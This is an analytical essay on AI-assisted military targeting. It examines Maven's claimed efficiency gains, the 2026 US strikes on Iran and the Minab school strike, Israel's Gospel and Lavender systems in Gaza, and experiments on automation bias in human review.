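
The best-known claim about Maven comes from Probasco's study of the XVIII Airborne Corps for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. She writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

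Her evidence includes interviews from June 2023 to February 2024, a visit to one development exercise, and data that the corps shared. But the study is about how soldiers and companies developed the software, and deliberately leaves out the details of its use. It does not define performance, explain how anyone compared it with 2003, report whether the targets were correct, or tie the result to a particular exercise. CSIS dates the result to 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022.

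The corps developed its use of Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The exercises test whether information gets from a sensor to a gun, but they don't reproduce civilian movements, such as families moving into an abandoned depot. The range would also have been a good place to measure how accurately the cell selected targets, because the organisers know what every object there is and could count the real targets the cell missed and the wrong ones it approved.

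The figure of 2,000 probably refers to the staff of the whole air operations centre, not to the 25-person dynamic targeting cell inside it. Probasco's phrase "benefitted from" is consistent with this distinction, but later versions of the claim omit the phrase. Whitworth said the cell itself had 2,000 personnel, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write of "a team of 2,000".

The corps's cell had 20 people, and the 2003 cell had 25. If the corps matched the 2003 rate of about 140 targets a day, each person handled seven a day instead of just under six, a gain of a quarter. That could understate the software's benefit, because the 25 relied on a large headquarters. But the 20 also had help from the contractors' engineers and from everyone who had labelled images for the models. The work differed too, since the corps was directing mainly artillery and missiles, and air strikes take far more coordination.

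Cukor estimates that analysts spend roughly 97 hours collecting data for every three hours of analysis. At that ratio, software that collects data ten times faster would cut 100 hours of work to 12.7, an eightfold gain. Removing the collection entirely would leave three hours, a 33-fold gain. A hundredfold gain would leave only one hour, so analysts would also have to spend two-thirds less time on analysis. Cukor gave his percentages in an interview, and they do not describe every job in a headquarters, but they suggest that better access to data could explain a very large saving, though not one of 99%.

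Other figures also suggest smaller gains. The corps' record of 267 points of interest in a day for Ukraine is less than twice the 2003 cell's average, and its 70 on other days is half that average. Those numbers may reflect how many targets Ukraine could use, and the Ukrainians decided whether to strike. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, Whitworth says that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year. The software clearly saves time in collecting and passing on data, but none of this evidence supports a hundredfold gain in selecting sound targets.

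### Where the delay moves

Maven's best-documented gains are in the Army's artillery and missile strikes. Aircraft still depend on the 72-hour air tasking cycle, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no system that uses AI to manage the whole cycle. They expect that software could assign aircraft to targets within minutes, as delivery companies assign parcels to vans. With human review, they estimate that this step might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

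They see poor access to data about the military's own forces as the main obstacle. In their example, a target requires four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two available F-35s that can carry two missiles each, with two pilots to fly them. Unless the software has the squadron's training records, someone has to contact the squadron to ask whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile. Units often keep such records in local spreadsheets and worry that others will misread them or find mistakes. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing in 2006, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still ordering units to open up their data in January 2026.

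Faster detection also gives the people who validate targets more to do. If a model searches ten times as many images and 55% of its flags are still wrong, the staff receive ten times as many real targets and false alarms. Better models would reduce the false alarms, but some checks take time however good the software is. To find out whether families sleep in a warehouse, someone may have to watch it overnight. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that when software speeds up some steps, leaders may underestimate the people and time needed for the remaining judgements.

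Maven can also store damage assessments and show new video of a target after the strike, but the staff still have to wait for a satellite or drone to film the target. Delays in assessment can add to the work of selecting targets. If a model misclassifies a wrecked tank as a working one and nobody has recorded the result of the first strike, the wreck goes back to the reviewers as a new target.

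## What did the 2026 strikes on Iran show about selecting targets at speed?

The US and Israel used AI on a larger scale in their attack on Iran than any armed forces had before, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The Pentagon called the US part Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command gave running totals of the targets it struck, which allow a rough comparison with earlier wars.

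### Targets per day

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in four days, according to Bloomberg's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) puts the total at 5,500 by 11 March. The US count passed 10,000 in late March and 13,000 in under 40 days.

| Date | US targets struck so far | Days since the start | Average per day |
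|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3–4 March | over 2,000 | 4 | 500 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | 11 | 500 |
| Late March | over 10,000 | 21 to 31 | roughly 320 to 480 |
| Before 9 April | over 13,000 | under 40 | over 325 |

The first day was the only one on which US forces reached two-thirds of the 1,500 targets a day that Brigadier General Carpenter wants. They averaged 450 a day over the next ten days and roughly 260 a day after 11 March. Their average for the whole period was about a fifth of the 1,500 he wants.

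None of these reports defines a target, so a naval base with a dozen buildings could count as one target or twelve, and a second attack on the same building might or might not add to the total. The number of strikes also differs from the number of targets. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or about 1.8 strikes per target. The nearly 900 strikes reported for the first 12 hours may therefore have hit far fewer than 900 targets.

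The US total excludes the Israeli targets, which a separate staff selected. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that the two countries divided the work, with Israel attacking missile launch sites in western Iran and the United States attacking launch sites and naval targets in the south.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines and war* reports that the US and Israeli air forces together probably flew more offensive sorties (flights by single aircraft) on 28 February than the United States did on the first day of serious fighting in either 1991 or 2003, when it flew about 1,300 each time.

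Over the whole campaign, whether the pace of strikes on Iran exceeded that of the 2003 strikes on Iraq depends on which Iraq strikes are counted. Aircraft and missiles struck an average of 663 aimpoints a day in Iraq, about twice the Iran average of 325 targets a day, but most of those strikes supported ground forces. Excluding that support, the Iraq average was 144 aimpoints a day, less than half the Iran average. The real difference is larger if the Iranian targets had several aimpoints each.

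The Royal United Services Institute commentary *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* overstates the case when it calls the first day's tempo "unachievable by humans alone". At half an hour per target, 21 reviewers on duty around the clock could check 1,000 targets in a day, and planners had much longer than a day to prepare the opening strikes. Outsiders cannot calculate how much the software raised output per person because they have no figure for how many people worked on targets in Iran.

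### What the AI tools did

Captain Timothy Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, told Manson that AI screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification and harder analysis. It also generated "points of interest" for them. He declined to name the tools and said they do not make targeting decisions. Cooper said on 11 March that AI could cut tasks from hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Neither said how long people spent on each target.

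Other accounts give the software a larger role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. The Post reports that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Two people familiar with its use told the newspaper that Maven and Anthropic's Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

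Claude's role is less clear. Manson's unnamed sources called it central to the operations against Iran. The Economist reports that Maven used Claude only "to some extent", and not for tasks such as identifying objects in images. Both accounts could be right if Claude mainly searched and summarised reports for the staff. The accounts also conflict on whether Israel used Maven. Five people told the Post that it did, but the Economist writes that Israel uses different software.

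Screening alone could make a considerable difference. US officers told the Wall Street Journal that human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence their forces collect. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the XVIII Airborne Corps, cited a classified study in which staff using the software could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. That tenfold gain is much smaller than the hundredfold gain in the best-known claim about Maven. The study also concerns planning and does not indicate how many of the targets were correct.

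### Targets prepared before the war

A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a war with Iran. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a reference number and an agency responsible for updating it. Israel also brought a target bank listing thousands of Iranian sites and the munitions needed for each, which the Economist says astonished American planners. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets.

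One person familiar with the planning told the Post that planners had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the final weeks before the attack. Three others said that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the operation's speed and scale. After the war began, the United States brought in more analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed.

No published figures separate the targets on the original list from those that staff developed during the war. The fall from 1,000 targets a day to about 260 is consistent with prepared targets running out, but a shortage of munitions or a change of plan could also have caused it. Staff were not necessarily developing 260 new targets a day late in the campaign, because they may have held back some prepared targets or attacked some places twice.

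### The school in Minab

On the first morning, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. After hearing of attacks elsewhere, teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children, and some parents were at the school when the missiles struck.

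Reported death tolls differ:

- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said in the first days that the strike had killed 150 students.
- Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead in early March. A later figure from state media was 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.
- Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, including 120 schoolchildren.
- A Bloomberg investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

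Searchers never found the remains of three children, which may explain the difference between the counts of 120 and 123. The US government had not confirmed a death toll by mid-March, when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted the journalist Banafsheh Zand. She said all the figures came from the Iranian regime and asked why boys would have been at a girls' school. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors.

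A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school US forces hit was the intended point of impact, and it ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike on something else. People made the error when they chose the target, before the war started.

The target record was about ten years out of date. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the military compound. According to the Post's analysis, a wall separated the two by 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Bloomberg reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility in February 2026.

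### Why the checks did not stop the strike

The school was a planned target for the first day, so nobody had to identify it within minutes, as they would a moving launcher. At least six safeguards could have stopped the attack.

First, either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for keeping the record up to date, a person familiar with the process told the Post. The same person said the volume of targets may have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Central Command. The public does not know which of the two organizations was responsible, or when anyone last reviewed the record.

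Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen writes in a later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", because commanders were in a hurry to provide targets for the start of the war.

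Vetting is optional, but it could have exposed the old intelligence. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. No published account establishes whether anyone vetted this target.

Searching the no-strike list would have helped only if the school had its own entry, and published accounts do not show whether it did. Anyone who looked up the building in the target database would have found it listed as a military facility.

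The legal review and the collateral damage estimate also rely on the target file. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard has no obvious reason to object. The staff who made the estimate would not have expected children inside either.

The Pentagon's civilian harm specialists did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of their posts, and officials told Bloomberg that planners had also decided not to involve the specialists. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. They include mapping civilian life around a target, which might have revealed the school. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have been enough.

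### What the inquiry has found

By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command had worked out the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. Two days later Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command, who submitted findings to Central Command in April.

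The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's findings. The fullest account comes from officials who took part in the inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously in September. They described many small failures rather than a single disastrous decision. They said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets, and that poor information about the site, the staff cuts and too much reliance on AI also contributed.

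In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to release the findings after the US elections. On 9 November the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. The public therefore has only a UN report and the recollections of unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own office to another.

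Damage assessment could have helped prevent similar errors. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two phases within a week, and that these pointed to US responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, in which DIA analysts would have reviewed all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said the third phase and the investigation could have run at the same time. A US official disagreed, saying the investigation was meant to replace the third phase because the case needed an independent inquiry.

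Central Command also allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews. This restriction may have protected the inquiry, but it kept the information from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used it to look for other outdated records.

### Whether AI played a part

RUSI's commentary attributes the strike to human error caused by old data and careless checking. It describes AI tools as "almost certainly" involved somewhere, perhaps in modelling the strike or choosing the weapon, but offers no direct evidence. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was to blame. Officials who spoke to the New York Times also considered new technology an unlikely cause.

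The investigators who spoke to Bloomberg said AI played a contributing role. They said staff entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims, used to take hours, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the investigators could not explain why they expected this.

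Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts do not promise.

The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. None of them describes an AI model misidentifying a picture of a playground as a military base. The classification was wrong before it reached Maven, which supports RUSI's view. The investigators say the software moved the error along quickly and some staff believed it was checking the data. Their evidence about that belief is weaker, because they did not say how many people held it or whether any of those people handled this target.

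If CNN's reporting is right that the target-development platform was already warning that the intelligence was old, at least one automated check worked and people overrode it. Staff using Maven may not have seen those warnings, and the commanders who bypassed them may not have been the same people who trusted Maven too much. The published accounts do not settle this, but they suggest that people both trusted Maven too much and paid too little attention to the target-development platform.

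After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would rule out a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. So an automated check was feasible, but Maven did not have it on 28 February.

### Many checks, one record

Maven combines many sources of data, but the analyst's remarks from 2019 were in a system that did not feed the main target database. Any person or program that relied only on the database's outdated record would have reached the same wrong conclusion about the school.

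Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files are wrong, and a reviewer who looks at fresh evidence catches 80% of the errors, leaving four. A second reviewer with different evidence and the same success rate would leave fewer than one on average (20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8). But if reviewers only read the file and confirm that it is complete, all 20 errors remain, however many people sign off. Adding a reviewer helps if that person has new information, such as a recent image.

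Israeli forces had the same problem in Gaza. An analyst told the Economist that when strikes killed civilians, the staff often found that Hamas had left the building and families had moved in. The Israeli military rechecked its targets periodically, but not often enough.

The pitch and the separate entrances had been visible in satellite images for years, and rechecking a first-day target need not have taken long. Six analysts working 12-hour shifts and spending half an hour on each target could check 1,000 targets against recent images in about a week. The actual task was larger because the list of candidates ran to thousands and kept changing. At the same rate, checking 5,000 candidates in a week would take 30 analysts, a substantial team but a small one compared with the air operations centre of 2003.

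Software could also have done part of this work. The Decoder suggests automatically comparing target locations with public services such as Google Maps and sending discrepancies to a person. The school also had a website, and archived copies show that the school was beside the compound. Such a comparison would produce false alarms, and an enemy could label a weapons store as a school. But the comparison would have given reviewers information that did not depend on the target file.

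### Time per target and the error rate

In the 2026 campaign, US forces struck 1,000 targets in one day and averaged more than 325 a day for over a month. How carefully people checked those targets is unknown. Bloomberg's "several minutes" refers to the time taken to prepare a target list, but its report does not say how many targets were on the list. If Maven sorted 1,000 targets in ten minutes, that would be 0.6 seconds each, too fast for anyone to have read the files. At that rate, any serious human review would have had to happen before or after the sorting. Central Command has not published how long human review took or how many targets reviewers rejected.

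The error rate is also unknown. The few errors that have become public are only those that journalists and investigators happened to find, so dividing them by 13,000 targets would probably give too low a rate. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse, for example, would probably attract little attention. The number of deaths doesn't measure the error rate either. HRANA, a human rights monitor in Washington, counted almost 1,800 people killed in Iran by about mid-March, most of them civilians. That total covers Israeli as well as US strikes, and a strike on a correctly identified military target can also kill civilians.

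The Economist writes that the new systems locate targets far better than the old ones and cause fewer civilian casualties per strike. Commanders told the magazine that their target banks are generally reliable. The article gives no figures for either claim. To test them, independent reviewers could draw a random sample of the targets and compare each target's file with evidence from the site. Even if they examined 300 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 130 of the 13,000 targets.

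## How much do people check when machines propose the targets?

Armed forces that use targeting software stress that a person approves every strike. That person may have watched a building all night or only glanced at a screen, and the paperwork can look the same either way. Outsiders know little about how reviewers worked during the strikes on Iran. They know more about Gaza, because Israeli intelligence officers have described their work there to journalists. Researchers have also run experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice.

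### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software proposes striking a house because it has linked a resident's phone to a militant group. Checking who sleeps there may take all night, while dismissing a proposal to strike a farm lorry may take only seconds.

The reviewer also needs to see the evidence behind the proposal, because they can't check a score of 87 out of 100 on its own. If the file shows that the score depends on calls from one phone in May, the reviewer can ask who has carried the phone since.

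As the Minab strike showed, some of the information has to come from outside the target file. For the house, recent video might help, as might an informant who did not supply the phone number.

Human review works as a check only if the reviewer is free to reject targets. An officer will tend to approve them if superiors count approvals, or if the officer must justify rejections but not approvals.

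The share of proposals that reviewers reject does not show how well they check. If they approve all 1,000 targets on a list, the list may be excellent or they may be missing its errors. A commander could find out by adding false targets to the list, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to test screeners. If reviewers caught 10 of 50 false targets, they would probably miss about four in five real errors of the same kind. Published accounts of the strikes on Gaza and Iran contain no such figure.

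### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used two main systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender rates people.

According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Gospel combines the output of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former military leader said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank.

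Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the system generated 100 new targets a day during the 11-day war of 2021, when analysts had at times produced 50 a year. +972 Magazine quoted the remark in its November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*. That rate would yield 1,100 targets over the war, but an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, said in a talk that data science had helped the military hit 450. Kochavi's rate may not have lasted for the whole war, or the military may have left many of the targets unstruck.

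By its own count, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, or about 430 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) puts the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021, the air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. The target bank also ran low in this war, but two people familiar with the operation told the Post that AI refilled it so quickly that the bombing continued without interruption. The software thus eased the shortage of prepared targets that has limited other air campaigns, and the people who vetted targets had more to check.

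*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, made the system of that name public. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched for people who resembled them. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones could raise a person's rating.

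Officers chose the cutoff rating above which a person became a potential target. Four of the six said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number depended on the cutoff the officers chose. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, so that aircraft could bomb it.

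### What a 10% error rate means

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. If the other 10% were errors and the same rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. With a sample of 300, sampling error would put that number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

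The real number could be higher, because the 10% applies only to the rating at which the staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A reviewer who considered such people "affiliated" would have counted Lavender's mistakes as correct. Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Unless that estimate was too low, a list of 37,000 must have included at least 7,000 people who belonged to Islamic Jihad or to neither group.

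A sample can show that about one name in ten is wrong, but not which ones. One officer told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically". The duty to call off a mistaken attack applies to each target, and an error rate for the whole list does not help commanders meet it.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, long enough to make sure the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He described himself as a "stamp of approval". This check would catch some mistakes, but not the one he called the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. An examination of the expected harm to civilians followed.

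The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described what the newspaper had asked about as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its contents were not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm.

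| Account | Source of the information | Reported check | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine, on Gospel | A former intelligence officer | A person looks over each target | Not "a lot of time" |
| Abraham, on Lavender | The senior officer B. | That the target is male, then expected civilian harm | About 20 seconds for the first part |
| The Washington Post, on both systems | People familiar with the work, including a soldier | Varied from full vetting to no corroboration | 3 minutes to 5 hours when analysts vetted |
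| IDF | Official statement | Independent examination by an analyst | Not stated |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes as "likely incorrect" the reports that operators had only seconds to decide. It argues that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. The paper cites 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Post, but the newspaper's investigation from that year only partly supports this account. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

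The accounts are compatible if the checks varied with the unit, the week and the rank of the target. One of Abraham's sources defended spending officers' time on checking senior commanders and accepting the machine's margin of error for junior militants. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also finds the official and unofficial versions partly consistent, because both describe software that collects and sorts intelligence before a person looks at it. They differ on what that person then did, and a directive requiring an independent examination does not prove that one took place.

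The evidence for the scoring system is stronger than the evidence for the 20-second figure. Three people described the scores to the Post, and in 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave a lecture about a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, in which the officer said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that it has no system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing his own work. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military favoured speed over accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

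The length of the checks seems to have been partly a choice about how quickly to bomb junior militants. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them had done nothing but vet names, in 12-hour shifts, they could have spent half an hour on each of 37,000 people in about 15 days. At 20 seconds each, they would have finished in about two hours. Some cases needed far more than half an hour, though, and a check goes out of date when someone moves house or gives away a phone.

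### Evidence, independence and refusal in Gaza

An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that went to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. A former senior official told the Post that even the person preparing a report might not have known. The commanders therefore could not give machine predictions the extra scrutiny they might have needed, and longer reviews would not have solved this problem.

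Some estimates of civilian harm also lacked independent information. A soldier described a program his unit used in a campaign to bomb about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated how many people were still in a district from the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead.

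Averaging over a district can also hide an occupied building. If a district has five identical buildings, four empty and one as full as it was before the war, average occupancy is 20%, so all five get a green light. A reviewer with only the program's output could not tell them apart. The soldier said that without AI, the military might have phoned residents to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

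B. told Abraham that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A source who worked in the military's targeting centre told +972 Magazine that staff felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they generated. All three accounts are anonymous, but they describe the same pressure to produce targets, and a reviewer who rejects a doubtful target lowers the day's count.

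Experts in international law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the deaths in Gaza resulted from human decisions. Commanders decided how high a rating was enough to make someone a target and how many sources an analyst needed. Abraham's sources say that in the early weeks commanders also allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, without weighing the harm case by case. The IDF denies assessing harm by category. Automation made commanders' decisions matter more because each one applied to thousands of people at once.

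### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Military crews have made mistakes both by relying too heavily on automated systems and by rejecting correct output. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Their crews had habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

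*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft with advice attributed to either a person or an AI system. The experiment also varied how well tested or trained the adviser was described as being. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

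People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference. The researchers did not assign people to different levels of experience, so those with a little may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to what they knew. The results therefore don't show that a short introductory course would make reviewers more credulous.

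Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer, so the test shows the effect of the advice directly. Someone who drops a correct answer after bad advice has relied on it too much. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, the cadets had better-calibrated trust in the algorithm and were less prone to automation bias.

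The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Timing may also explain it, because the public took the test before July 2023 and the cadets took it almost two years later, when chatbots and their mistakes had become much more familiar. The cadets also volunteered, and 293 of the 529 the course director invited did not complete the survey.

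Neither experiment recreated a targeting cell. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, so their results are weak evidence of how people perform eleven hours into a shift. Nobody pressed them for more targets, and no one would die if they were wrong. Identifying an aircraft has a correct answer, while whether someone is a "Hamas operative" depends partly on how the term is defined. Neither experiment tested language models, which can argue for a recommendation and answer objections. A fluent explanation might help a reviewer spot a mistake, or it might make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

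In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. B. described something similar in Gaza, saying that the staff checked Lavender's choices at first but stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

Reviewers who check less carefully as a model improves can cancel out much of the benefit. Suppose 10% of a model's proposals are wrong and alert reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so that 2% of all proposals are errors that reach the aircraft. If an improved model is wrong only 2% of the time, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch just 10% of the errors, 1.8% of all proposals are still errors that reach the aircraft.

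### The September 2026 hearing

Critics of automated targeting took their case to Congress on 16 September 2026. As Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports, witnesses argued that a human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses:

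- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Some of them, or their organisations, had already taken positions on Gaza. Feldstein had told the Post in 2024 that faster targeting, doubts about accuracy and a higher tolerance for civilian deaths had together raised the death toll. Human Rights Watch had published criticism of the four Israeli tools.

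None of the five represented the armed forces or a company that builds the software. People who run such systems could have said how long reviews take and how many targets reviewers reject. Without that information, the experience in Gaza and the experiments give good reason to doubt that approval always amounts to control, but they do not show how often approval falls short of it.

### Would analysts do better without the software?

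Defenders of the software reply that people also make mistakes without it. Tired analysts miss things, and an overloaded staff may never open the file that would have shown a target to be a school. Software that does the searching could give them more time to verify targets. In its statement, the IDF makes a similar argument, saying its tools help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. It later told the Post that the tools had minimised collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

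According to the Post, the volume of intercepted conversations sometimes overwhelmed Unit 8200's analysts. Software could search the conversations but could not always interpret them. For example, Hamas operatives used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the system could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. Better language models may have reduced that problem since.

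Everyone in B.'s unit had lost people on 7 October, and he told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger cannot distort a formula in the ways it can distort a person's judgement, but people chose the formula's training data and threshold during the same war.

To show that the software improves accuracy, the military would need to compare its error rate with that of the process it replaced. Before the war, an officer had to cross-check evidence that someone was a senior militant, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. Nobody has published an error rate for that work, so Lavender's 10% error rate could be better or worse. Two people told the Post that an internal audit of a language-processing tool had found it less accurate than a human officer. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison, but it covers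 only one component and may be out of date.

Even if the error rates were equal, a longer list would wrongly include more people. At a 10% error rate, a list of 50 senior commanders would wrongly include five people, and a list of 37,000 would wrongly include 3,700. The old process was too slow to produce a list that long.

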